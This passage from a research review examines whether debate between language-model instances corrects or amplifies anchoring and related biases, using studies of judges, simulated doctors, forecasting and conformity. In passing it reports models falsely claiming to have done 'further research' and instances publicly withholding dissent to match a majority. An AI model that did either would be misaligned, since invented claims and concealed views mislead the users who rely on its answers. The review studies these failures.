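Huang and colleagues applied this method to ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was clearly anchored. The words of the anchoring hint mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network, so the team called the effect shallow. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a faster approximation of the method on 100 multiple-choice questions and also found that the effect was concentrated in Llama's earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, it was in the middle and later layers, so the effect is not shallow in all models.

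They also didn't find one component responsible for the bias. They scored, out of 1, how well a small part of the network could account for the anchor's effect. Sets of connections between components scored 0.92 to 0.97, while sets of whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most, so a fix that works on a base model may fail on the tuned version that people use.

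*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) gives a reason for caution about such explanations. Six open models mostly shifted their probabilities towards the anchor, but by considerably different amounts. Valencia-Clavijo then calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer's probability. The part containing the anchor did not necessarily contribute more when a model's answers moved towards the anchor.

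All of this evidence comes from small open models, because researchers need access to the internal values. It is still relevant to standard debate, where an instance that saw the planted number usually keeps it in context while reading the other answers. Whatever carries the number's influence can therefore operate again in every round.

### Does longer reasoning help?

If anchoring comes from answering too quickly, more reasoning should reduce it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 12,350 calls to seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. It used 30 short managerial scenarios, five for each of six biases, from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In the anchoring scenarios, the model estimates a quantity on an 11-point percentage scale. The biased version first asks it to compare the quantity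 with a given number, and the control version does not.

Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but the models' actual use was very different. With the highest limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 could not switch reasoning off and often went over the lowest limit. Because the requested limits were a poor measure of how much the models reasoned, Kraishan compared bias with the tokens actually used.

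All seven models were anchored. On average the anchor moved the answer by 16% of the scale, or between one and two of its ten steps. The shift ranged from 11% for the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 20% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. These figures compare answers given with one anchor to answers given with none, so they are not an anchoring index.

Reasoning for longer did not reliably make any model less biased across the six biases combined. Reasoning models were slightly more biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring on its own either, but a one-line instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced it slightly in all five scenarios.

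With only five scenarios, the test could easily have missed a moderate reduction in anchoring. The models also averaged at most about 3,400 reasoning tokens on any scenario, so the result does not cover the very long reasoning that current models can do. The result is still evidence against the idea that a few hundred or a few thousand more tokens will reliably remove the effect of an anchor.

In the same experiment, anchoring was the only one of the six biases that clearly moved the models in the direction it moves people. The effects of four others pointed the opposite way in all seven models, though with so few scenarios the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same options as gains or as losses. A debate that reduces one of the other biases might therefore do nothing for anchoring.

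Kraishan's result appears to conflict with SynAnchors, where the reasoning models did best. Those models also differed from the others in size and training, either of which could explain their lead. Kraishan made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off within the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The questions differed too. Reasoning may help a model recall relevant facts about the fjords of Norway, but there are few facts to recall about an invented managerial scenario.

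Prompting ordinary models to think harder has reduced anchoring in some tests but not others. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* reports that neither step-by-step reasoning nor reflection effectively reduced anchoring in GPT-4 and GPT-4o when the hint was presented as an expert's opinion. On one question, GPT-4's average answer was 10.0 without a hint. With step-by-step reasoning, the average was 13.5 after one hint and 8.7 after another.

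Huang and colleagues had more success with a prompt that made the model state its own standard for judging the question before answering. The index on the two-step questions fell from 0.39 to 0.31 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.46 to 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B. However, Qwen was anchored on 50% of the irrelevant-number questions, up from 35%. Simply giving the models another turn to refine their answers barely changed Llama's index and raised Qwen's to 0.56.

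Debate also gives an instance another turn and more reasoning. The results so far give little reason to expect that this alone will reduce anchoring, and Qwen's higher index after a second attempt suggests that it could increase it. If debate does correct the bias, it probably does so through what the other instances contribute. Copies given the same planted number may add little beyond more reasoning from the same starting point. An instance that was not given the number, or that brings up a relevant fact, can contribute something the anchored instance would not have produced by reasoning for longer.

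## The view that discussion exposes errors and corrects bias

On the hopeful view of debate, another instance can correct a bias because it gives reasons that can be checked. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so an instance that cannot work out how to count the gems in a treasure chest may still recognise the right method when another instance explains it. A wrong answer to such a problem also has to rest on a wrong step or a false fact, and every extra reader is another chance to catch it. If readers catch more real mistakes than imaginary ones, wrong answers should lose support from round to round. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea, that truthful arguments are easier to defend than false ones, as a central premise of debate before a human judge. In the paper's experiment, however,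 manipulative styles of argument still swayed the judges.

This argument applies less well to anchored estimates. If Strack and Mussweiler are right, such an estimate may rest on facts that are true but all favor the anchor. Another instance reading the reasoning would find no false step to correct, but it could supply facts that point away from the anchor, and there is good evidence that this helps people.

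### Considering the opposite

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested the remedy on 60 car mechanics and dealers, most with more than ten years in the trade. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Half of the experts then gave their own estimate. The other half first heard that a friend of his disagreed with the price, and were asked to give reasons against it before estimating.

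| | Estimate after 2,800 marks | Estimate after 5,000 marks | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Arguments against the price | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

Giving arguments against the price, an exercise psychologists call "consider the opposite", removed two thirds of the gap. In earlier research, even an explicit warning about the bias and its direction had not reduced anchoring.

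The friend's opinion makes this result harder to interpret, because it was itself evidence and may also have made a polite mechanic more willing to contradict a customer. In a second experiment, which did not involve a friend, 31 students estimated the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run. They first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, after being told that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked the numbers. Some then listed three arguments for the outcome, some listed three against it, and the rest listed none.

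Arguing for the outcome raised students' estimates and arguing against it lowered them, whichever anchor they had seen. Arguing didn't reliably change the gap between estimates after high and low anchors. The effects of the anchor and the argument added together, so an argument cancelled an anchor only when it moved the estimate the other way. Students who saw 80% and argued against the outcome gave estimates about 0.4 standard deviations lower than students who saw 20% and argued for it. With so few students, that reversal may be due to chance.

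Exchanging reasons is therefore not enough to reduce anchoring in a debate. If three instances have all seen a high number and each argues for a high answer, their arguments will add to the anchor's effect. If they make the same arguments whatever the anchor, the answers after high and low anchors will move together and the index will not change. At least one instance has to argue against the direction of the anchor. The usual debate prompt asks only for an updated answer, so the debate depends on the instances already disagreeing.

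The people in these experiments also thought of the arguments themselves, whereas an instance in a debate reads someone else's. The experiments didn't test whether reading an argument works as well as thinking of one. However, after looking inside Llama, Huang and colleagues suggested that more balanced material in the prompt might dilute an anchor's influence on a model, and an opposing answer would provide such material.

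Considering the opposite can also do harm. Mussweiler and colleagues warn that people who wrongly believe something has influenced them may "correct" an accurate judgement. Debate would lead to the same mistake if one instance talked another out of a sound estimate.

### The first debate results

The case for debate between models began with Du and colleagues, who first released their results in 2023. Their main model, ChatGPT-3.5, is long out of date, but later researchers have mostly been testing their claims. These are their percentages of correct answers with three copies and two rounds:

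| Task | Single answer | Answer after reviewing itself | Majority of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths problems | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on every task. On the school maths problems it beat the majority vote by only four points, and each score had a margin of error of about that size.

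The most striking evidence that discussion corrects errors comes from debates in which all the copies of a model start out wrong. When asked to calculate 10+20×23+3−11×18, one copy answered 269 and the other 369. After reading each other's working, both gave the correct answer, 275. A vote on the first answers could not have produced 275, because neither copy had proposed it. However, either copy might have found the mistake by redoing the calculation alone.

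In an example with two different models, ChatGPT and Google's Bard were asked how long a download would take if an interruption forced it to restart from the beginning. Bard answered 100 minutes and ChatGPT answered 120. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT accounted for downloading the whole file again and reached the correct answer of 160. On a set of 20 such problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved 17.

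Results were more mixed for facts. One copy placed the birth of the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez in Spain and another placed it in Cuba. Both then settled on Cuba, and each stated that it had confirmed this by "further research", though neither had any means of doing research. Du and colleagues acknowledge that copies unsure of a fact will converge on one version whether or not it is correct. In another exchange, a copy wrongly stated that the computer scientist David S. Johnson had won the Turing Award in 2013. After reading the other copy's biography of him, it correctly added the Knuth Prize but kept the Turing Award.

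Du and colleagues found it very hard to persuade a copy to change its answer when all the copies had given the same answer from the start. They saw this difficulty as a possible way to measure how confident a model is in a fact. The same difficulty could keep debate from correcting anchoring if a planted number pulled every copy to the same figure. Du and colleagues did not test this, and agreement that comes from an anchor may well be easier to break than agreement that comes from knowledge.

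### Later tests of the same procedure

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) repeated the school maths experiment with the original prompts, three copies and two rounds, but on the complete test set instead of 100 problems. Debate again beat a single answer, by 83.0% to 76.7%, but a vote over three independent answers reached 82.5%. The debate used nine answers in total, and a vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The second round of discussion did not improve on the first, after which the debate had scored 83.2%.

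One result in the same paper partly supports the hopeful view. When GPT-4 reviewed its own maths answers without outside help, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% over two rounds. If a model can't reliably find its own mistakes, it needs outside help to correct them. The paper recommends reliable external feedback, such as the result of running code, which is much stronger feedback than another copy's opinion.

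Debate has also done badly on tasks that Du and colleagues had not tried. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, compared with a majority vote over the opening answers. When Kaesberg and colleagues increased the number of rounds from one to ten on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions each require several facts, accuracy fell. In Du and colleagues' experiments, more rounds had steadily improved accuracy on arithmetic.

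The hopeful view should predict roughly this pattern, because common-sense judgements offer less to check than sums do. Anchored guesses also offer less to check.

*The Cost of Consensus* comes closest to testing whether discussion helps because of the reasons exchanged. Teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B tried 1,017 maths problems with awkwardly large numbers, in three rounds. A single answer was right 25.6% of the time. Teams scored 58.8% when members read one another's solutions, 61.0% when they revised alone, and 63.2% when they read solutions to unrelated problems. If discussion worked mainly by exposing errors, relevant solutions should have helped more than irrelevant ones.

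The result is somewhat weaker evidence against debate than it looks, because the unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic and the copies saw only about the first 140 tokens of each reasoning text, which makes checking harder. While reading other solutions in the debate, Qwen copies corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers from one round to the next and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones. But revising alone worked at least as well and used less than a third of the tokens.

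### Simulated doctors

Medicine offers a more direct test of bias, because doctors sometimes settle on a first diagnosis and stop looking. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 15 published case reports in which doctors blamed a misdiagnosis on cognitive bias. They added one unpublished case and gave GPT-4 Turbo only the information available when the original doctors made their error. A diagnosis takes the place of the anchor in these cases, so the study is indirect evidence about the effect of planted numbers.

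One instance played a junior doctor who gave a first diagnosis and, after the discussion, a final one. A second played a colleague told to act as devil's advocate and correct anchoring and confirmation bias, and a third kept the record. Two larger teams added either a specialist or a senior doctor who steered the discussion towards cognitive biases. Each team went through each case five times, for a total of 80 runs per team.

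The first diagnosis was wrong in every run. After discussion, the junior doctor gave its most likely diagnosis and an alternative. One of the two was correct in 64% of runs for the three-member team, 69% for the team with the specialist and 76% for the team with the senior doctor. Three human doctors who worked through the same cases were correct 48% of the time, counting their alternatives. In one case, a young woman had sudden chest pain and a radiograph that the notes described as normal. The first diagnosis was a blood clot in the lung, but the team with the senior doctor correctly diagnosed a collapsed lung in all five runs.

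The jump from 0% to 76% is much too large to attribute to discussion. The prompt told the junior doctor to make swift assumptions and to welcome feedback, so the experimenters built in both the mistake and the willingness to drop it. The final score also allowed two guesses, while the first diagnosis allowed one. In an earlier version of the study, *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024), the leading diagnosis was right in 71% of runs, and counting the second guess raised that to 80%. Neither version had a control in which the junior doctor reconsidered the diagnosis without discussion.

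Since every case was a known misdiagnosis, changing the first answer was always right, and a team that rejected every obvious diagnosis could have scored well. Without cases in which the obvious diagnosis was correct, the study could not distinguish correcting errors from simply rejecting obvious answers.

The 80 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are repetitions of 16 cases. In the earlier version, the team found the right diagnosis in all five runs of 12 cases and in none of the runs of three others. GPT-4 Turbo may also have been trained on some of the published reports, though its success in all five runs of the unpublished case is mildly reassuring. The study does show that a model can abandon a bad first answer when another instance is assigned to attack it, but not how often the attack was necessary.

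### Three small models and a jar of disks

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the view that discussion corrects errors. Its experiments did not include a planted anchor, so the results are about accuracy, and applying them to anchoring is an inference. But the paper compares each group's conclusion with the average of its members' answers before the discussion, which separates the effect of discussion from the effect of pooling answers.

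Earlier experiments had found that people estimate better in small groups that talk their way to agreement than in a larger crowd whose answers are averaged. The new study put three inexpensive models through the same procedure: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It has three stages:

1. Each instance answers alone and writes a short justification.
2. One instance of each model joins a chat and tries to reach a consensus. It has its own answer and justification in front of it but learns the others' views only from what they write. All three post one message per round, in random order, for up to ten rounds. The prompt asks for messages of about seven words, the average in the human experiments.
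3. Each instance reads the whole chat and answers again in private. The prompt says that it may return to its first answer, adopt the consensus or give a new figure.

In the main task, the models estimated how many small plastic disks a glass jar held in each of 14 photographs. The true numbers ranged from 38 to 589, and a one-euro coin beside the jar gave the scale. Twelve groups worked on each photograph, and 167 of the 168 groups reached a consensus.

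Error was the squared difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true number, so an estimate of half the true number counts as badly as an estimate of double. The average of a group's three opening answers had an error of 0.195, and its consensus had an error of 0.164. This means the typical estimate of the number of disks was off by a factor of about 2.8 before discussion and about 2.5 after. Discussion clearly helped, but the groups still estimated poorly.

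The average error of the members' individual estimates also fell, from 0.230 before the chat to 0.159 in the private answers afterwards, slightly below the error of the consensus. This suggests that the models had not agreed on a number merely for the sake of agreeing.

The mean of 12 consensus estimates was also much more accurate than the mean of 36 individual ones. The paper reports a p-value of 4×10⁻⁸³ for this difference, but calculated it from 2,000 random subsamples of the same answers. The comparison within each group is better evidence, and it showed an improvement of about 0.4 standard deviations.

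The study also tested whether the models needed to talk. In a separate condition, each instance saw the other two members' numbers and revised its own without conversation. This improved the estimates, but the consensus after a chat was better still, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is some evidence that discussion helps more than exchanging numbers alone. Some of the difference may be due to extra turns, since the chats allowed up to ten and the numbers-only condition allowed one revision. The seven-word messages also left little room for evidence. An instance could say that another had ignored the disks at the back of the jar, but it could hardly explain how it had reached its own estimate.

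The first number posted in a chat could also act as an anchor, but each instance already has its own answer by then, which probably limits the effect.

### Reviewing papers and forecasting football

In the next task, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, on the conference's scale from 1 to 10. The organisers had chosen half for oral presentation and rejected the rest, and the rejected papers matched the accepted ones in length. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues removed the authors' names and acknowledgements, then used Brier scores to compare the ratings with the organisers' decisions.

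All 600 groups reached a consensus, which predicted the conference's decisions better than the average of the same group's opening ratings, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Ratings given in private afterwards were also better than the opening ones, but this time they mostly repeated the consensus and did not improve on it. The conference's decisions are an imperfect standard because reviewers often disagree, and the models may have been trained on some of the papers. Both problems affect ratings from before and after the discussion, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement.

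The last task was the 2026 men's football World Cup. Before each round, the models gave probabilities for who would win the 12 first-round groups and the 32 knockout matches. They could not search the web, and their training data ended before the draw in December 2025, so they could not have remembered any results. Each event had 12 individual forecasts and four group forecasts. To score them all on the same question, the researchers used the probability each forecast gave to the favourite on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The models did not give private answers after the chat.

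Forecasts made with discussion were more accurate than those made without it on 31 of the 44 events. Brier scores calculated from the average probabilities the paper lists for each event are about 0.184 without discussion, 0.176 with it and 0.165 for the market. The difference between the discussed forecasts and the market could easily be due to chance. That result is impressive for models without news of injuries or form, though the undiscussed forecasts were not clearly worse than the market either.

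Some of this small gain may be luck. The favourites won 35 of the 44 events, or 80%. The forecasts gave them an average chance of 63% without discussion and 64% with it. Because favourites won so often, adding one point to every favourite's chance would by itself have produced a little under half of the improvement. With more upsets, the same extra confidence would have helped less or even made the forecasts worse. A single tournament can't show whether the models had found better reasons or had just become slightly more confident.

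### Copies and the best member

The same study also shows the most important limit on the view that discussion corrects errors. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the jar task with groups of three copies of one model, changing nothing else. The consensus was not detectably better than the average of the copies' opening answers for any of the three models. Mixed groups did improve, by about half a standard deviation, in equally small samples.

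An experiment can miss an effect because it is too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about four to six times more probable if discussion among copies had no effect than if it had one. Statisticians regard this as moderate evidence of no effect. Copies also showed no detectable improvement on a subset of 20 conference papers, although mixed groups did improve. The researchers did not test copies on the football forecasts.

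This comparison partly makes up for the lack of a re-asking control. The copies had the same photographs and the same number of rounds to reconsider, so if another look at the jar had been enough to improve the estimates, theirs should have improved too. The copies lacked a member that tended to make different mistakes, since a model's copies share many of its errors.

A single model sometimes did better than a mixed group, however. On the jars, the average of Gemini's undiscussed estimates was more accurate than the mixed groups' consensus. Gemini also beat the mixed groups at football, and Claude Haiku beat them on the conference papers. The other two models did worse than the mixed groups on both the jars and the papers. A user who knew in advance which model was best at a task would have done better to ask that model several times, without discussion. But the best model changed from task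 to task, and a mixed group did fairly well without anyone having to know which model was best.

These results could also arise if the weaker models simply moved towards the strongest one, without any model exposing an error. The consensus would then be better than the average of the three models and worse than the strongest alone, as it was on all three tasks. Copies of the same model would gain nothing, because none is stronger than the others. One way to test this explanation would be to look for groups whose consensus fell outside the range of their opening estimates and closer to the truth.

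The distinction matters when only some instances have seen an anchoring number. If discussion works by exposing errors, an instance that has not seen the number should be able to correct one that has, even if it is the weaker model. If the weaker models mainly defer to the stronger one, the outcome depends on which of them saw the number. An anchored stronger model could then lead the others to adopt its estimate, and the discussion would spread the bias.

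## The view that discussion spreads and strengthens bias

If weaker models move to whatever a stronger one states, discussion will spread errors as easily as corrections. Suppose three copies read the same high number and all answer too high. Each then reads two other answers close to its own, which look like independent support, although all three come from the same model and the same prompt. A copy that leans lower sees two higher answers and may raise its own. As the copies agree, their messages become more general and leave out the facts that count against the answer. The group ends with the mistake it started with, and a user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability will trust the answer more.

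Discussion could make a bias worse by spreading it from an affected instance to an unaffected one, or by moving the group's average further in the biased direction. It could also reduce disagreement without moving the average. When the answers are numbers, this is easy to mistake for a stronger bias, because the group looks more certain even though its anchoring index has not changed. In a choice between two options, though, losing disagreement can strengthen the bias, because instances that join a biased majority can turn a 55–45 split into a unanimous verdict.

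Most of the evidence for this view comes from experiments on choosing between options. None of the experiments introduced a number before an estimate, so applying their results to anchoring is an inference.

### Judges and critics

The most direct test of whether debate increases bias is in *Judging with Many Minds*. One model instance, the judge, reads a question and two answers by unnamed models, scores each answer out of 10 and prefers the higher-scoring one. A second instance, the critic, reads this verdict, criticises it and gives its own scores. The judge can then revise its verdict. The exchange runs for three rounds, and the judge's last verdict counts.

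The researchers tried nine pairings of four models: R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. They used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 439 pairs from a collection with human preference labels. They ran every debate with the original prompt and again with each of four changes:

- swapping the order of the two answers (position bias)
- making the second answer longer without making it better (verbosity bias)
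- adding a statement that most people prefer one of the answers (bandwagon bias)
- asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict (chain-of-thought bias).

The last of these is only loosely a bias, since reasoning before giving a verdict might legitimately improve it. The judge and the critic both saw each change, so the setup resembles a group in which everyone has read the anchor.

When R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B debated itself on MT-Bench, its position consistency fell from 0.772 before the debate to 0.696 after the first round. It was 0.700 after the second round and 0.702 after the third. Consistency for the other three biases showed the same pattern. Verbosity consistency, for example, fell from 0.736 to 0.654 and ended at 0.658. Consistency fell in the first round for every pairing, on both sets of questions and for all four biases. The average drop was about 8 percentage points,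 and later rounds barely changed the scores.

The paper concludes that debate amplifies bias. However, added randomness would also lower any consistency rate. The researchers limited randomness in sampling by fixing the random seeds and setting the temperature to 0.01, but a debate can still be unstable. Any change to the prompt alters the critic's wording, and the judge then responds to different criticism. The prompt also encouraged the critic to disagree, so it would tend to find some fault with either version of the verdict, and trivial details could determine which fault it found.

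A control for this would repeat the debate after a change that favours neither answer, such as rewording an instruction. The paper reports no such control, no condition in which the judge reconsiders alone, and none with a neutral critic.

The published averages allow a rough check. If the debate added no bias and only reversed a little over 9% of verdicts at random, in both the original and the altered version, consistency would fall most where it had been highest, because random reversals make some matching verdicts differ and some differing verdicts match.

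| Bias | Consistency before debate | Actual fall after one round | Fall from random reversals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 83% | 11.1 points | 11.1 points |
| Position | 78% | 9.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Verbosity | 74% | 8.4 points | 8.1 points |
| Bandwagon | 73% | 4.4 points | 7.8 points |

A single rate of random reversal reproduces three of the four falls in consistency almost exactly, so those falls don't require an increase in bias, although one could have produced the same figures. The calculation ignores ties, which the judges could also declare. The fourth fall, for bandwagon bias, was much smaller than randomness alone would predict, and discussion may even have weakened that bias. This fits the amplification view poorly, because bandwagon bias is the closest of the four to conformity.

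The direction of the changes would help to settle the question, but the paper reports only how many verdicts stayed the same.

The same paper tested a "meta-judge", which reads several independent verdicts and picks one or writes its own. Its consistency was only 1.4 points below that of a single judge. Reading other judgements therefore need not reduce consistency much, and the problem seems to come from the exchange with the critic. The cause may be what this particular critic contributed, because a critic built to ignore answer order kept position consistency close to its starting level or raised it.

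### How a slight preference could take over

Okawa (ICML 2026) explains how a modest bias could grow into a consensus by adapting a physics model of how the atoms in a magnet come to point the same way. In each round, every instance chooses between two options. Conformity pulls it towards the options the others chose in the previous round, and its own initial bias pulls it towards one option whatever the others do. Sampling noise makes the choice more random.

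Let m be the group's leaning, which is +1 if everyone chooses option A, −1 if everyone chooses option B and 0 if the group is evenly split. In simplified form, the leaning in the next round is

tanh((λ × z × m + b) ÷ T)

Here λ is the strength of conformity, z is the number of other instances that each one sees, b is the initial bias and T is the sampling temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1 but hardly changes small numbers, so conformity multiplies a slight leaning by about λz/T in each round. The predicted threshold is λz/T = 1, above which a slight leaning grows from round to round and below which it stays modest.

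For example, if T is 1 and b is 0.1, 55% of the opening answers are A. If λz is 2, the share choosing A rises to about 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% over the next four rounds. If λz is 0.5, the share levels off at about 60%. These figures are for a very large group. In a group of three to ten instances, random variation makes the change around the threshold gradual.

Okawa tested the idea on two realistic tasks, with seven rounds of debate in each. In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each planned how to invest $10,000, and Okawa measured bias as the share they put into US companies. In the second, six copies of GPT-3.5 or six of GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's on 148 MT-Bench questions. Bias here meant preferring the answer written by the judge's own model.

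At temperatures below 0.5, the groups settled on a biased consensus within a round or two and performed worse. At 0.8 and 1.4, they resisted the initial bias better. The judging result is more convincing because human verdicts show which answer people preferred. A large US share in a portfolio is not obviously a mistake, since US companies make up much of the world's stock market. Okawa also measured the portfolios' returns over only about five weeks.

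Temperature is also an imperfect test of conformity, because a low temperature makes the opening answers more lopsided before any discussion. In the formula, cutting T from 1 to 0.1 turns the 55–45 opening split into 88–12 even with no conformity. The bias in Okawa's low-temperature groups grew after the opening answers, but there was no re-asking control to show how much it would have grown without discussion.

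Further tests used a simpler task, a choice between two letters or between giving a job to Jane or to John. Instances saw only what the others had chosen, without reasons, so these tests isolate conformity better than a debate does. Okawa fitted the formula to models from five families. DeepSeek-V3 conformed most, and the Llama models also conformed. The GPT models had negative λ, meaning they tended to move away from the others' choices. Yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano became nearly unanimous at low temperatures, even with a weak initial bias. Copying cannot explain that if their λ was negative. A likelier cause is that each instance mostly picked the same option on its own.

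The formula covers choices from a fixed list, and Okawa leaves continuous answers to later work. This limit matters for anchoring because an instance that answers with a number can move part of the way towards the others. Conformity would then normally pull the estimates towards the middle of the group without enlarging a shared error.

### Dissent that nobody hears

In Okawa's model, an instance has one answer and everyone sees it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, separate the answer an instance states to the group from the one it gives when asked privately. Their model of a discussion has three main quantities:

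- **c**, the withholding rate, is the probability that an instance whose private answer differs from the majority it sees will state the majority's answer anyway.
- **a**, the internalization rate, is the probability that an instance that has done this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- **γ** (gamma), the net correction rate, is how often open disagreement moves private answers from wrong to right, minus how often it moves them from right to wrong.

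The last of these, γ, equals ρ(2r − 1), where ρ is the probability that an instance reconsiders when it openly disagrees with everyone it can see, and r is the probability that reconsidering leads it to the right answer. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.8, γ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Now take a group in which almost everybody is wrong. In each round, the few instances with the right answer lose a fraction c × a of their number through withholding and gain a fraction (1 − c) × γ through open disagreement. The gains exceed the losses only if the withholding rate is below

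c* = γ ÷ (γ + a)

With γ = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the critical withholding rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If dissenters withhold 40% of the time, the correct minority loses 8% and gains 18% in each round, so it grows by 10%. If they withhold 80% of the time, the minority loses 16% and gains 6%, so it shrinks by 10%.

If instances never internalized what they stated, c* would be 1, and the right answer could survive in private however often they withheld it. γ would be zero if reconsidering were no better than chance, and a small minority could not win however open the instances were. Anchored guesses may come close to this case, because an instance often cannot tell which of two guesses is better. The formula also applies only when each instance sees at least three others, which excludes a judge debating a single critic.

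This may explain why some studies found large gains from debate and others found none. Below c*, a group can overturn a wrong majority, which a vote can never do. Above it, a group tends to keep its initial majority answer, right or wrong, so discussion mostly reproduces the opening vote. Du and colleagues' sums may have fallen on one side of c* and common-sense questions on the other. But Mansuri and colleagues did not estimate the rates for those earlier experiments, so this remains a hypothesis.

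They estimated the rates in new experiments with nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the main task, five instances formed a hiring panel. All five saw a briefing that favoured the weaker of two candidates, and only their combined private notes showed that the other was stronger. In each of three rounds, an instance stated a recommendation and could reveal one note. The researchers asked for its private answer in a separate query. The panels could not argue freely, so the task mostly tested whether instances pooled information and yielded to a majority.

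Discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate rose above its own critical rate. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks, one on pooling clues and one on medical diagnosis. Instances withheld more when told that the team valued agreement and less when told to answer honestly.

Mansuri and colleagues also controlled the withholding rate directly in four models. When their software replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When it published every private answer instead, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, all newer, already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private.

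That result suggests silent dissent is not the main problem in newer models. The estimated rate counts every time an instance moves to the majority's answer, even when new evidence has persuaded it. Models that reason before answering withheld less than GPT-4o-mini but more often adopted the majority's answer in private too, which lowered their critical rate. They also tended to share notes that supported their own choice. In all six models where the researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, discussion then helped more.

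The threshold is less strict in practice than in the model. Groups that began with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicted, usually after someone revealed a decisive note. On a benchmark of questions that need several facts, the estimated critical rate was always zero, yet some groups still gained from discussion. The model has no term for evidence that changes everybody's mind at once, and the hopeful view of debate relies on such evidence.

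### Giving up correct answers

Debate often leads models to abandon correct answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested ten groups of three agents, with each agent running GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, five times. After two rounds of debate, the groups were less accurate than a majority vote over their opening answers in 21 of the 30 pairings of group and benchmark.

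| Group | Benchmark | Vote without debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, two Mistral | Exam questions (MMLU) | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| Three Mistral | Exam questions (MMLU) | 33.6% | 24.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | Common sense | 58.2% | 50.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | School maths | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | School maths | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| One of each | Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.8% | 63.4% |

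The worst losses came in groups containing Mistral, the weakest of the three models. Many of the other differences were small enough that they could be due to chance, and debate raised accuracy in six of the ten groups on school maths, where reasoning is easiest to check. Even so, the table shows that having a better model in the group does not guarantee that the others will follow it. Two Llamas and a Mistral did worse on all three benchmarks when they debated than they would have done by voting.

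Among the answers that changed, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This can happen even when models are more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one, because a group that starts mostly right has more correct answers to lose. If 80% of opening answers are correct, abandoning 5% of those lowers accuracy by four percentage points, while fixing 15% of the wrong ones raises it by only three. In Hao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, however, debate corrected exactly as many majority answers as it made wrong.

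An instance was most likely to give up a correct answer when no other member of the group shared it. This may be conformity, but it may also be a sensible response to evidence, since a careful reasoner should become less confident when two other participants independently reach a different answer. Copies' answers are not independent, however, so it is a mistake to give them the same weight. Instances whose answers no one else shares are also probably less certain to begin with, and might have changed their answers if asked again without any discussion.

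The researchers then told the instances that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This instruction does not help a model that cannot tell which answer is correct, and it did not reliably reduce the number of correct answers the instances abandoned. In many cases the number rose.

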